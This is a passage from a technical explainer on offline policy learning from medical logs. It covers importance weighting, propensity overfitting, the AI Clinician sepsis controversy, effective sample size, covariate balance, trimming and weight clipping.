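When 10–20% of the passive agent's training data came from its own actions, the performance gap between the two agents shrank substantially, and when half did, the gap vanished. The passive agent also did relatively better when the active agent took more random actions. This suggests that training on logs of human experts, who seldom act at random, may work poorly, though none of these experiments used human data.

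### Gaining by disagreeing with the log

Importance-weighted learning needs no critic, but it can also favor policies that choose actions that are rare in the data. It gives a case less weight when the policy is less likely to take the logged action, so the learner can raise the weighted estimate by avoiding the logged action wherever the outcome was bad.

Take ten patients with ten different contexts. Doctors choose between two drugs by flipping a coin, and six patients recover. Suppose that both drugs cure 60% of patients of every kind, so that every policy has a true value of 0.6. A flexible policy can repeat the doctor's choice for the six who recovered and reverse it for the other four. The six then have a weight of 1 / 0.5 = 2 each and the four have a weight of zero:

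$$\hat V_{\text{ipw}} = \frac{6 \times 2}{10} = 1.2, \qquad \frac{\sum_i w_i y_i}{\sum_i w_i} = \frac{12}{12} = 1.0.$$

The first estimate is a recovery rate of 120%. The second, which divides by the sum of the weights $w_i$, is 100%, which is more believable but just as wrong. The policy has switched the four patients who didn't recover to the drug they didn't get. The log has no evidence of how they would do on that drug, so their outcomes drop out of the calculation, and the estimates rise even though the policy hasn't found a better treatment for them. This happens even with the best possible overlap, since every propensity in this log is one half. The problem arises because a policy flexible enough to treat every context separately needs several patients in each one.

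Swaminathan and Joachims (2015), in *The Self-Normalized Estimator for Counterfactual Learning*, call this problem propensity overfitting and show that its direction depends on how developers score outcomes. In a version of their example with 100 contexts and 100 actions, the right action in each context scores 2 and the others score 1. The logged actions were chosen at random, and no context appears twice. A policy that copies the logged action in each context has a weight of 100 on every case, so its estimated value is at least 100, although the best policy is worth only 2.

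Subtracting 2 from every score doesn't change which policies are better. But the scores become 0 and −1, and a policy that avoids every logged action has an estimated value of 0, the same as a perfect policy.

An average importance weight far from 1 is one warning sign, because the expected average is 1 for any policy fixed in advance if overlap holds. The average is 1.2 in the ten-patient log, and 100 and 0 in the two versions of the second example. Self-normalising, which divides the weighted sum of outcomes by the sum of the weights, keeps the estimate within the range of the outcomes. Swaminathan and Joachims found that learning with this estimator consistently beat learning with the unnormalised version on several classification problems.

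But self-normalising doesn't stop bad cases from dropping out, as the ten-patient log shows. It can also push a policy into gaps in support. *Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning* (2024) explains that moving probability outside the range of logged actions shrinks the sum of the weights, which raises the estimate.

Another fix, from *Counterfactual Risk Minimization* (2015), is to subtract a penalty for the estimate's variance. In the ten-patient log, every patient with nonzero weight recovered, so the estimated variance of the self-normalised estimate is zero and the penalty has no effect.

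Flexible outcome models are less prone to this particular failure. *Offline Contextual Bandits with Overparameterized Models* (Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues, 2020) describes two hypothetical logs. The first records random choices between two actions, and the second records the opposite action in every case. The best policy is the same for both logs, and one outcome model can fit both because its predictions for the two actions don't conflict. But if all the scores are positive, an importance-weighted learner that can fit every case copies the logged action each time, so it learns opposite policies from the two logs.

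Their experiments with large neural networks showed the same difference in sensitivity to the logged actions, and the outcome models also produced better policies. However, these experiments gave every action a positive propensity in every context. The researchers caution that importance weighting may do better when overlap fails or the outcome model is too simple.

### Restricting the learner to eligible actions

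*Offline Policy Optimization with Eligible Actions* (Liu, Flet-Berliac and Brunskill, 2022) shows that sequences of decisions make it easier for bad cases to drop out. In one of its examples, a patient can have a risky operation or an alternative that is equally likely to score 1 or −1. Half the patients who have the operation score 1 immediately. The other half need a long series of further procedures and score −5 whatever the doctors do.

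Twenty further choices between two options can form about a million different sequences, so a log of ordinary size will lack most of them. A policy that chooses the operation and then follows a sequence missing from the log gives every −5 case a weight of zero. The self-normalised estimate is then 1 for the operation and about 0 for the alternative.

Restricting the learner to actions whose estimated propensity exceeds a threshold doesn't reliably prevent this. As the previous section showed, a fitted model can assign a sizeable propensity to an action that nobody took in similar cases. Even an action with a high true propensity may be missing from a small log.

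Liu and colleagues use the logged cases directly. Their method, POELA, lets the policy take an action in context $x$ only if someone took it in a logged context within a distance $\delta$:

$$A(x) = \{a : \text{the log contains some } (x', a) \text{ with } \mathrm{dist}(x, x') \le \delta\}.$$

After each training step, the method sets the probability of all other actions to zero and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to one. If $\delta$ is so small that none of the ten patients has a neighbour, the policy must copy the doctors, and the self-normalised estimate returns to 0.6. With a larger $\delta$, the policy can choose among drugs that similar patients received.

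Liu and colleagues prove that this keeps every neighbourhood in the calculation. At any step, the importance weights within distance $\delta$ of a logged context add up to at least

$$1 - \delta L |\mathcal{A}|,$$

where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions and $L$ limits how quickly the policy's probabilities can change from one context to the next. With 25 actions, the bound is 0.75 if $\delta L$ is 0.01, but it falls to zero at 0.04. The guarantee therefore requires small neighbourhoods or a policy that changes slowly between similar patients.

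They first tested the method on a simulator of brain-tumour growth, with 30 monthly decisions about whether to give chemotherapy. The simulated doctors followed a fixed nine-month schedule 70% of the time and otherwise acted at random. Scores ran from 0 for random treatment to 100 for the best policy learned by trial and error. The table shows averages over five runs:

| Policy | True score | Estimated minus true score |
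|---|---|---|
| Eligible actions (POELA) | 95.9 | −1.3 |
| Importance weighting with a propensity threshold | 77.0 | 16.1 |
| Importance weighting with a variance penalty | 77.3 | 15.7 |
| The fixed nine-month schedule | 68.1 | not reported |

The true scores of the two alternatives had standard errors of about 14 points across runs, so the size of POELA's lead is uncertain. Two critic-based methods scored below 20 in this test, where the recorded state left out information that affects later outcomes. With that information added, one of these methods scored almost 100 and POELA about 90. Restricting the learner to eligible actions therefore looks most useful when the records leave out important parts of a patient's state.

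The team also trained policies on the records of 14,971 intensive-care patients with sepsis. On held-out patients, POELA had an estimated score of 92.3, compared with 90.2 for the propensity threshold, 86.9 for the variance penalty and 81.1 for the clinicians. The 95% intervals for POELA and the propensity threshold overlap. POELA's effective sample size was 437 out of 2,995 patients, while the two alternatives had just under 300. Unlike the tumour scores, the sepsis scores are importance-weighted estimates, because no patient was treated under a learned policy.

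## How evaluation on the same records hides the error

Before a learned policy reaches patients, its developers usually test it on cases they kept out of training. This catches mistakes due to luck. In the 1,000-case example, the rare action with 8 recoveries out of 10 would average 5 out of 10 in fresh records, and the developers would see the drop. But the held-out records come from the same doctors and have the same gaps as the training cases, so the developers can't use them to find out whether the policy is wrong to recommend drug B for patients with kidney failure.

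Sepsis treatment is the best-documented example because many groups have trained policies on the same public intensive-care records and disagreed in print about the results.

### The AI Clinician

Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) described the most prominent of these policies in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They trained it on 80% of 17,083 intensive-care admissions at one US teaching hospital. Each patient had a set of 48 measurements for every four hours, for up to 72 hours, and the researchers sorted these sets into 750 groups of similar readings, or states. The actions were the usual 25 combinations of doses of intravenous fluids and vasopressors, the drugs that raise blood pressure. A patient who survived for 90 days scored 100, and one who died scored −100.

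The researchers used the training records to estimate how often each action led from each state to every other state, then computed the policy with the highest expected score in the resulting model. They repeated this 500 times with different groupings of patients, scored each policy on the remaining 20% of admissions by self-normalised importance weighting, and kept the one whose lower confidence bound was highest.

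The final test used 79,073 admissions to 128 other hospitals, with death in hospital as the outcome. The AI Clinician's estimated value was 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the doctors. It would have given vasopressors 30% of the time, compared with the doctors' 17%, and less fluid on average. Mortality was also lowest among patients whose doses were close to those the AI Clinician recommended.

A rough conversion suggests that the AI Clinician's estimated score of 84.5 is close to the highest possible value, although the policy only adjusts two routine treatments. In the test hospitals, 16.4% of patients died, which would give an average score of about 67 without discounting for later outcomes. The doctors' reported value was 56.9, so discounting seems to have taken off about 15%. If it took the same share off the AI Clinician's score, the policy would score about 85 if nobody died. Discounting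 takes less off the scores of patients with short stays, so the policy's score could also be high partly because the calculation favoured such patients.

The confidence intervals did not reveal the error. Komorowski and colleagues resampled the test patients 2,000 times, and the middle half of the estimates ran from 84.3 to 87.7 for the AI Clinician and from 54.7 to 58.8 for the doctors. The AI Clinician's range is narrower, even though its estimate depends mostly on patients whose doctors treated them as it would have. Resampling can't show how the other patients would have fared under the AI Clinician's treatment. If 25 patients match a policy and all of them survive, every resample of those 25 gives a survival rate of 100%.

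### A value better than zero mortality

*Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) studied policies built in nearly the same way, using data from 19,275 sepsis patients in the same database. Its co-authors included Komorowski and two others from the AI Clinician paper.

Some learned policies have tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Doctors treat most such patients aggressively, and many die anyway, so the log contains plenty of evidence linking aggressive treatment to poor outcomes. It contains almost no evidence about leaving these patients untreated, so that option can rank highest even if its estimated outcome is only mediocre.

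The recommendations also depended on the random starting point used to sort patients into states, which has no medical meaning. When the researchers repeated the sorting into 100 states from different starting points, the resulting policies agreed with the first policy on only 26% of treatment choices. With 200 states, agreement fell to 14%.

They then estimated the value of a learned policy from the model that had produced it. In this setup, stays lasted 13 steps on average and each step discounted the final score by 5%, so a policy with mortality $m$ has a value of roughly

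$$V \approx 0.95^{13}\,\big(100(1-m) - 100m\big) \approx 51\,(1-2m).$$

The doctors' mortality of 21% corresponds to a value of about 30, and zero mortality would correspond to about 50. The model's estimate for the learned policy was 70. To reach 70, the policy would have to save every patient and also cut the average stay to about seven steps, since $0.95^7 \approx 0.70$.

Readers can at least recognize an impossible number as an error. If the model had returned 45, the implied mortality would have been about 6%, which would look like a medical breakthrough but could have come from the same kind of extrapolation.

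### Which patients the weights keep

Importance weighting avoids the model's overestimates, but over a sequence of decisions it leaves few patients to learn from. On average, only 25 of Gottesman and colleagues' 3,855 test patients had a non-zero weight, because the weight is zero unless a patient's doctors made the recommended choice at every step.

Those 25 patients had unusually short records, averaging 3.7 steps, or about 15 hours, compared with 13 steps for all patients, because a short stay gives the policy fewer chances to disagree with the doctors. Even a policy that always took the doctors' most common action matched only 167 patients, whose stays averaged six steps.

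The study compared the learned policy with the doctors' own policy, random treatment and no treatment. The learned policy appeared best under a doubly robust estimator, but part of that estimate came from the same optimistic model. Under self-normalised weighting, which did not use the model, the learned policy's advantage vanished and never treating anyone appeared to work best.

For example, suppose a log covers 700 mildly ill and 300 severely ill patients. Doctors give a drug to all the severely ill patients and a random half of the mildly ill ones. Of the mildly ill patients, 95% survive with or without the drug, and of the severely ill ones, 60% survive with it. Under the doctors' decisions, 84.5% of all patients survive.

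The policy "never treat" matches the records of 350 patients, all of them mild cases. Each has a weight of 2, and the self-normalised estimate of the policy's survival rate is 95%, more than ten percentage points above the doctors' rate. The doctors' rate includes the severe patients, but the policy's estimate leaves them out because none of them went untreated. If every severe patient would die without the drug, the policy's true survival rate is 66.5%.

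Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024) found a similar problem in *Position*. They ran more than 17,000 evaluations on a public sepsis dataset, and the apparent performance of learning algorithms changed considerably with the evaluation method and the definition of reward. Under some combinations, random treatment scored higher than the learned policies. A developer who tries several of these methods and reports the most favorable result adds another form of selection to those already described.

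### Effective sample size

Gottesman and colleagues recommend always examining the distribution of the importance weights. The most common summary is the effective sample size, which the statistician Leslie Kish defined as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

*A Causal Framework for Evaluating ICU Discharge Strategies* (2026) explains the effective sample size, $n_{\text{eff}}$, in terms of variance. If outcomes have the same variance $\sigma^2$ at every weight, the weighted average has variance $\sigma^2 \sum w_i^2 / (\sum w_i)^2$, the same as an ordinary average of $n_{\text{eff}}$ cases.

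Gottesman and colleagues use the term differently, to mean the number of patients with non-zero weight. Their figure of 25 equals Kish's only if all 25 weights are the same. If one patient had a weight of 100 and the other 24 had a weight of 1, Kish's formula would give $124^2 / 10{,}024$, or about 1.5. Their count is therefore an upper limit, and the true amount of information may be much smaller.

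Low effective sample sizes are common. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026) evaluates a learned policy for preventing blood clots after a stroke, and reports an effective sample size of 93.6 out of 44,894 patients and a largest weight of nearly $10^{15}$. It cites a rule of thumb that the effective sample size should be at least 10% of the sample. The 25 and 167 matching patients in the sepsis study are 0.6% and 4.3% of its sample, so even the policy closest to the doctors' habits falls below that threshold. Two comparison policies in *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation* (2026) had an effective sample size of 1 out of 500.

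However, the effective sample size can be high even when overlap fails. In the invented log, the 350 untreated mild patients have equal weights, so "never treat" has an effective sample size of 350 out of 1,000, well above the 10% threshold. Kish's formula measures how evenly the weights are spread over the patients who match, so it can't detect a group in which nobody matches.

The average weight does better here. It is 0.7 instead of 1 because 30% of the patients belong to the missing group. But this check is less reliable for long sequences. A few patients with very large weights should account for most of the average, and if the sample contains none of them, the average falls far below 1 even when overlap holds.

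Developers can raise the effective sample size by evaluating a policy that spreads its recommendations over several actions per state, as Gottesman and colleagues suggest, because more patients' recorded treatments then match the recommendations. But the estimate applies to that policy, and a hospital that always followed the top recommendation would be using a different one.

### Mortality among patients who matched

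Some studies don't use the weights and instead plot mortality against the gap between the recommended and the actual dose. They assume that if the policy is good, patients should do best when the gap is zero. The plot in the AI Clinician paper showed the expected U shape.

Gottesman and colleagues drew the same plot for their own learned policy and got the same U shape. They also got a U for random treatment and for no treatment. For vasopressors, the three curves were indistinguishable.

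Doctors give higher doses to sicker patients, who die more often. Under "no treatment", the gap is the dose the patient received, so mortality rises with the gap whether or not the drug helps. The other two policies produce a similar pattern because the researchers defined dose levels by splitting the non-zero doses into quarters. Most doses are small, so the typical dose in every level but the highest is close to zero on the scale of the plot.

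### The dispute over the AI Clinician

*Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Jeter, Josef and colleagues, 2019) points out that in most of the original paper's 500 models, a policy of giving no drugs had a higher estimated value than the doctors' treatment. Jeter and colleagues saw this as a warning sign and argued that importance weighting had distorted the comparison. Some patients die despite the best care, and those deaths lower the doctors' score. The same deaths hardly affect the AI Clinician's score if it would have treated those patients differently.

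Jeter and colleagues also objected to the four-hour steps. Vasopressors act almost immediately, so a patient's blood pressure can collapse and recover within one step. The record may then show a normal pressure alongside a vasopressor dose, and a policy trained on it could learn to give the drug to patients with normal pressure.

When they couldn't get the code, they rebuilt the method, using one-hour steps and 5,366 patients who had all received both fluids and vasopressors. Mortality in this group was 40%, which corresponds to a value of 15 to 20, and their best policy had an estimated value of about 40. For one patient whose blood pressure stayed below the usual target for many hours, the policy recommended no treatment for much of that time.

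The original team replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019). They said the critics had used a small part of the original cohort and a different model, so the results had no bearing on whether the AI Clinician could be reproduced. They called the single patient cherry-picked and noted that the doctors had also tolerated the low pressure for more than ten hours, which suggests unusual circumstances. They also stressed that the AI Clinician was a proof of concept, far from ready for clinical use.

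The AI Clinician's developers agreed with the critics about how the weighting affects the evaluation of a no-drug policy. It discards every patient who received a drug, so it evaluates that policy only on the healthiest patients. They denied that this affected the AI Clinician, which recommends more vasopressors than doctors give and so is very different from a no-drug policy.

The reply is right that the reproduction can't show the original result was wrong, because it used a different cohort, a different step length and a separately trained model. But the reproduction did show that the general method can assign a high value to a policy that makes at least one alarming recommendation.

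The answer about the weights is less convincing. The patients who match a policy can be unrepresentative even if the policy doesn't resemble "never treat." In Gottesman and colleagues' test, the patients who matched a policy of copying the doctors' most common choices also had unusually short stays. The AI Clinician's evaluation depends on which patients matched it and how much weight each one carried, and the average dose and the share of patients on vasopressors don't show either.

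The AI Clinician's algorithm computed each policy from a model of how patients move between states, without importance weights, so Jeter and colleagues overstated their case when they wrote that the weighting taught it to avoid hard cases. Its developers used the weights when they chose among the 500 candidate policies. That step could still favour a policy that would have treated the patients who died differently from their doctors. Testing on the second database guards against choosing a policy that scored well by luck, but if doctors elsewhere treat very sick patients in much the same way, the same kinds of patients would drop out of that evaluation too.

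The critics had also asked for evidence that the model fitted the data, so Komorowski and colleagues used it to simulate 2.5 million patients treated according to the doctors' policy. Simulated mortality was 22.47%, against 22.5% in the records, and average length of stay was also nearly identical. This is good evidence that the model reproduces ordinary care. It barely tests the AI Clinician's recommendations, because the simulated patients mostly received the treatments for which the log has the most data.

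### The other 237 states

The reply's strongest point is about overlap. The researchers had restricted the AI Clinician to actions that doctors took "relatively frequently". In 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of the training decisions matched the recommended action.

That rules out the crudest criticism, that the policy recommends actions no doctor ever took. But 5% is a low threshold. The training set had 13,666 admissions with about 14 steps each, which works out to roughly 260 decisions per state. Five per cent of that is 13 cases, hardly more than the ten cases per rare action in the earlier example, where a learner almost always picked a treatment whose good results were due to luck.

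In the remaining 237 states, nearly a third of the total, doctors chose the recommended action 5% of the time or less. The count doesn't show how many patients this affects, since some states are much more common than others.

In *Trajectory Inspection*, Ji, Oberst and colleagues (2020) used the original team's published code and a similar cohort (20,090 admissions), unlike Jeter and colleagues. They found 15 states in which doctors had taken the recommended action at most 1% of the time. If their copy of the model is close to the original, doctors took the recommended action between 1% and 5% of the time in most of the 237 states.

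They examined one of the 15 states in detail. Patients in this state had mostly normal readings, and doctors usually gave them about 30 ml of fluid over four hours and no vasopressor. The learned policy recommended 848 ml and a substantial vasopressor dose. The state occurred 632 times in the training data, and doctors chose that treatment six times, which was evidently enough to get past the restriction on rare actions.

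One patient who passed through this state was recovering well from heart bypass surgery. Her doctors had already reduced or stopped both treatments and were removing excess fluid, after an earlier scan showed fluid in her lungs. The policy would have restarted both treatments at higher doses. In two of five simulated runs, the model predicted that she would leave intensive care within four hours of receiving vasopressors, although doctors would normally wean a patient off these drugs and watch for problems first.

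Ji and colleagues chose these cases because they looked suspicious, so the cases can't be used to estimate how often the policy gives bad advice. Still, they show that reading individual records can reveal a bad recommendation that a high average score hides. Another patient, who had advanced lung cancer and died of respiratory failure, survived in every simulated run.

### Checking covariate balance

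Statisticians can test importance weights without using outcomes. If the weights are right, patients who received different treatments should look alike once weighted, a property called covariate balance.

Excluding the kidney patients, 80% of patients on drug B in the hospital log had a severe infection, compared with 20% of those on drug A. Weighting each patient by one over the propensity of the drug they received makes both figures 50%. If an analyst wrongly sets every propensity to 0.5, the figures stay at 80% and 20%, and the error is obvious. Comparing the weighted groups can also reveal a gap in support. When the kidney patients are included, they make up a third of the weighted group on A and none of the group on B.

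*Evaluating covariate balance for long time horizon Markov decision processes* (Spear, Pope and Sebire, 2026) applied this idea to the standard sepsis setup, with four-hour steps and 25 actions. It compared groups of patients who received different sequences of treatment. On held-out patients, the weights improved balance for only the first two steps. When the researchers considered only fluids, which cut the actions from 25 to five, the improvement lasted for the first four steps. A typical sepsis record in this dataset has about 13 steps.

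They conclude that either the sepsis studies suffer from confounding or poor propensity models, or the test itself breaks down over long sequences. They overlook a third possibility because their derivation assumes that patients' later condition is independent of earlier treatment. If one group got vasopressors on Monday and another didn't, their blood pressures should differ on Tuesday even with perfect weights, because the drug works. Imbalance at the first step clearly indicates a problem, but at later steps it could partly be an effect of treatment. A fairer test would compare patients whose treatment had been the same up to that point.

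Spear and colleagues' findings about common repairs don't depend on this. Analysts often cap (clip) very large weights or self-normalise all the weights. With either repair, the weights appeared to improve balance throughout the stay, but Spear and colleagues traced this apparent improvement to the repairs.

If two patients received treatments with propensities of 0.5 and 0.2 at every step, their weights after two steps would be 4 and 25. After seven steps, the weights would be 128 and about 78,000, but a cap of 100 would make them equal. Once every patient has reached the cap, the weighted comparison is the same as an unweighted one, so the weights no longer correct anything and can't make the balance look worse.

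Normalising the weights can also hide the error. After enough steps, only one patient may still match a given sequence of treatments. That patient's weight is then the entire sum of the weights, so dividing by the sum gives 1, however wrong the weight was.

Even without these repairs, the usual measure of balance can mislead, because it divides the difference between two groups by that difference's standard error. In the sepsis data, the differences grew with time, but the standard errors grew faster, so the ratio fell and balance seemed to improve. Some of the variances became too large for the computer to store.

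### A narrower decision

Nanayakkara, Clermont and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying cardiovascular modelling with deep reinforcement learning*, reduced the sepsis problem to nine actions so that the log would cover each one better. Their policies still consistently recommended vasopressors for patients close to death, while doctors gave them about 40% of the time and less often in the final ten hours. The researchers point out that families often decide, with the doctor, to stop aggressive treatment, and that the records didn't include these decisions. Better coverage of the actions doesn't remove the confounding caused by these missing decisions.

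In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (OVISS), Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) studied a single yes-or-no decision. Each hour, their policy decides whether to add vasopressin for patients in septic shock who already receive norepinephrine, the standard first vasopressor. They trained the policy on 3,608 patients from five California hospitals and tested it on 10,217 patients from 227 other hospitals.

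The policy recommended vasopressin for 87% of the test patients, while doctors gave it to 31%. The policy's estimated value was significantly higher than the doctors'. In a separate weighted regression, the odds of death were 19% lower when the doctors' action in a given hour matched the recommendation.

The article reports several checks for confounding. By one calculation, an unrecorded factor could explain away the result only if it raised both the likelihood of following the rule and the risk of death by about 46%. The researchers also added hospital characteristics to the analysis, tested outcomes that the drug shouldn't affect, and repeated the analysis in restricted groups of patients. But the article gives no effective sample size, distribution of weights or other direct check of overlap, and its supplement lists no table or figure for one.

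The published counts show that of the 2,362 patients for whom the policy recommended vasopressin and doctors also gave it, only 338 received it in the recommended hour. At most about 510 other test patients neither received the drug nor had a recommendation for it. Treatment therefore matched the policy from start to finish for at most about 850 of the 10,217 patients, or 8%. If the value estimate weights whole stays, as importance weighting normally does, its evidence for starting vasopressin at the recommended time comes mainly from the 338 patients. Each of them would also have a large weight, because doctors rarely start the drug in any particular hour.

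The regression uses far more data because it compares individual hours. But an hour in which the doctor and the policy both hold off on vasopressin also counts as agreement, so the 19% isn't a direct estimate of the effect of starting it earlier.

The policy's advice departs furthest from practice for patients on low doses of norepinephrine, and the log has the least evidence about starting vasopressin in those patients. A quarter of the policy's recommendations, about 2,200, came when the patient was on 0.08 micrograms per kilogram per minute or less. Only a quarter of the doctors' starts, about 800, came at 0.17 or less, so even fewer came at 0.08 or less. Doctors do sometimes start vasopressin early, so there is some overlap, but it is weak.

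In the 628 held-out patients from the California hospitals, the estimated advantage had a confidence interval from −48 to 129. The link with mortality also lost statistical significance when the researchers used two-hour steps, weighted the parts of the reward equally or discounted later outcomes more heavily. In CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, critical-care physician Natalie Achamallah cautioned that OVISS doesn't show reinforcement learning to be better than clinicians at this decision. Kalimouttou and colleagues call for randomized trials before anyone uses the rule at the bedside.

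## Trimming cases and abstaining

An analyst can handle a gap in the log by trimming, which means dropping every context where a treatment's propensity is too close to 0 or 1 and making estimates only for the rest. In the hospital log, an analyst would drop the patients with kidney failure, none of whom got drug B, and compare the drugs for the other 200. The decision is harder when a few kidney patients did get B, because dropping them discards evidence.

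### Choosing a cutoff

Crump, Hotz and colleagues (2009), in *Dealing with Limited Overlap in Estimation of Average Treatment Effects*, derived the cutoff that minimises the variance of the estimated average effect. Write $e(x)$ for the propensity of B in context $x$, and suppose that outcomes have the same variance $\sigma^2$ under both drugs. A context then contributes

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{e(x)} + \frac{\sigma^2}{1-e(x)} = \sigma^2 k(x), \qquad k(x) = \frac{1}{e(x)\,(1-e(x))}.$$

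D'Amour and colleagues give the full variance formula, which has another term for differences in the effect between patients. Crump and colleagues avoid that term by estimating the average effect for the patients in the log rather than for the wider population.

If the analyst keeps a set $S$ containing a share $P(S)$ of the $n$ cases, the variance is the average of $k$ over the kept cases divided by their number:

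$$\mathrm{Var}(S) = \frac{\sigma^2\,\bar k_S}{n\,P(S)}, \qquad \bar k_S = \mathbb{E}\big(k(x) \mid x \in S\big).$$

Dropping cases with a large $k$ lowers the average, but it also leaves fewer cases. Adding back a small share $\delta$ of cases with variance term $k$ multiplies the variance by about

$$1 + \frac{\delta}{P(S)}\left(\frac{k}{\bar k_S} - 2\right),$$

so a case is worth keeping as long as its $k$ is less than twice the average. The cutoff $\alpha$ is the point where the two are equal:

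$$\frac{1}{\alpha(1-\alpha)} = 2\,\mathbb{E}\left(k(x) \;\Big|\; k(x) \le \frac{1}{\alpha(1-\alpha)}\right).$$

The analyst keeps contexts with $\alpha \le e(x) \le 1-\alpha$. The rule drops nothing if no case has a $k$ above twice the overall average. Crump and colleagues found that a fixed cutoff of 0.1 usually comes close to the optimum, and many analysts now drop cases with propensities below 0.1 or above 0.9.

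Suppose 300 patients fall into three equal groups with propensities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.01, which give variance terms of 4, 11.1 and 101. The standard errors below assume a yes-or-no outcome with the largest possible variance, 0.25.

| Groups kept | Patients | Average $k$ | Variance divided by $\sigma^2$ | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 300 | 38.7 | 0.129 | 18 points |
| 0.5 and 0.1 | 200 | 7.6 | 0.038 | 9.7 points |
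| 0.5 only | 100 | 4.0 | 0.040 | 10 points |

The rule drops only the last group, because its term of 101 is more than twice the average of all three terms. The largest remaining term, 11.1, is less than twice the average of the first two, so the rule keeps both of those groups. The threshold equation gives a cutoff of 0.071.

The 0.1 rule of thumb leads to the same choice, but only narrowly. If a propensity model estimated 0.09 for the second group, the analyst would drop that group too, although dropping it would hardly change the standard error. Smooth down-weighting, covered in the next section, avoids such sharp cutoffs.

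### A more precise answer about fewer patients

Suppose B raises recovery by 10 percentage points in the first group and 4 in the second, and lowers it by 20 in the third. The average effect is −2 points across all three groups, but +7 across the two that remain after trimming. The +7 is correct for those two groups, but a hospital that gave everyone B because of it would harm the third.

D'Amour and colleagues note that trimming changes the question unless the analyst assumes something like a constant effect. If the effect is constant, the answer for the first two groups also holds for the third. But the additive model of the kidney patients relied on that same assumption, and the analyst can't confirm it from the log.

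Trimming can also remove most of the log. If the cutoff is $\eta$, even the best possible prediction of the doctors' choices is wrong for at least a share $\eta$ of the kept cases. D'Amour and colleagues use this to bound the share of cases that can survive:

$$\text{share kept} \;\le\; \frac{1-\text{best possible accuracy}}{\eta}.$$

If a model can predict 97% of the choices, trimming at a cutoff of 0.1 keeps at most 30% of the cases. At 99% accuracy, the same cutoff keeps at most 10%. More detailed records protect better against confounding, but they also make doctors' choices more predictable, so trimming removes more cases.

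### Clipping the weights

An analyst who wants an answer for every patient can keep all the cases and clip the weights instead. Rather than cap large weights, Liu, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Policy Learning with Weight Clipping and Heaviside Composite Optimization*, switch to a different estimator where the weights would be too large. (This is a different team from the one behind POELA.) Write $b_i$ for the propensity of the action that the policy would take for patient $i$. The estimate is

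$$\hat V_{\text{clip}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\hat q(x_i,\pi(x_i)) + \mathbf{1}\{1/b_i \le \tau\}\,\frac{\mathbf{1}\{a_i=\pi(x_i)\}}{b_i}\,\big(y_i-\hat q(x_i,a_i)\big)\right].$$

For patients whose $1/b_i$ is at most the threshold $\tau$, this is the doubly robust estimator. For the rest, it uses the outcome model alone. That reduces the variance, but any error in the outcome model for those patients stays in the estimate as bias.

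The team chooses $\tau$ by minimising an upper bound on the mean squared error. With outcomes between 0 and 1, the bound is

$$(\text{share of cases clipped})^2 + \frac{2}{n}\,\mathbb{E}\left(\frac{\mathbf{1}\{1/b \le \tau\}}{b}\right) + \frac{2}{n}.$$

The first term allows for an outcome model that is as wrong as possible on the clipped cases. For "give everyone B" in the three groups above, $1/b$ is 2, 10 and 100. With 300 patients, the bound is about 0.26 without clipping and 0.14 if the last group is clipped. With 3,000 patients, it is 0.026 without clipping and 0.11 with it, so the method would no longer clip.

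The switch happens at 600 patients, when the last group has 200 members and about two of them have received B. Crump's rule drops that group however large the log is. The two rules differ because clipping is meant to estimate the value for all three groups, which a large enough log makes possible without the outcome model.

Clipping also limits how much the theoretical guarantees weaken as the overlap floor falls. Earlier bounds on how far a learned policy falls short of the best one grow with $\sqrt{1/(\eta n)}$, where $\eta$ is the smallest propensity. If the floor drops from 0.1 to 0.001, such a bound becomes ten times larger. Liu and colleagues' bound replaces $1/\eta$ with the clipping threshold, but adds a term proportional to the square root of the share of cases clipped. If 1% of cases are clipped, that term is 0.1 before constants, and more data reduces it only by allowing a higher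 threshold.

Their experiments varied the number of cases but kept the floor fixed. In a simulation with three treatments, only 1.5% of the logged cases received the worst one. Over 30 runs at each sample size from 400 to 1,000, the clipped learner came closest to the best policy, followed by the doubly robust learner. The plain weighting learner did worst and didn't improve with more data. This setup suited clipping because the rare treatments were also the bad ones. A rare treatment that works better than the usual one would be a harder test, because the clipped learner would have to identify it using an outcome model fitted to few cases.

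They also used data from a randomised trial of information sessions about weather insurance, with 4,715 farming households. The task was to choose which households to invite, assuming a profit of 100 yuan per insurance policy sold and a cost of 15 yuan per session. The clipped learner earned an estimated 46.71 yuan per household, against 46.12 for the doubly robust learner and 38.87 for plain weighting. The lead over the doubly robust learner is small. Because the trial assigned the sessions at random, the comparison also provides little evidence about how the learners perform under weak overlap.

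Girard, Bibaut and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Best-in-Class Regret for Contextual Bandits*, quantify the extra loss when overlap has no floor, although their learner runs new trials. The learner clips the weights and raises the threshold as data accumulate. In one mid-range case of their theory, the total loss relative to the best policy over $T$ trials grows as $T^{0.50}$, compared with $T^{0.43}$ when overlap has a fixed floor. After 10,000 trials, that is about twice the loss, ignoring constants.

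None of this helps where the propensity is zero. For the kidney patients, the clipped estimator returns the additive model's prediction of 0.5, and a learner that maximises that estimate will still give them B.

### What to do with the dropped cases

An analyst who only wants to estimate an effect can leave the dropped cases out of the report, but a developer has to decide how the system will handle similar patients, who will keep arriving at the hospital. For each one, the system has to abstain (give no recommendation), defer to a doctor, or apply whatever rule was in use before.

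Gutman, Sheiba and colleagues (2025), in *From Observational Data to Clinical Recommendations*, show how to value a policy that sometimes defers. They assume that doctors will treat deferred patients as they always have, so the recorded outcomes of those patients can stand as they are:

$$V(\pi) = P(\text{recommend})\;\mathbb{E}\big(Y(\pi(x)) \mid \text{recommend}\big) + P(\text{defer})\;\mathbb{E}\big(Y \mid \text{defer}\big).$$

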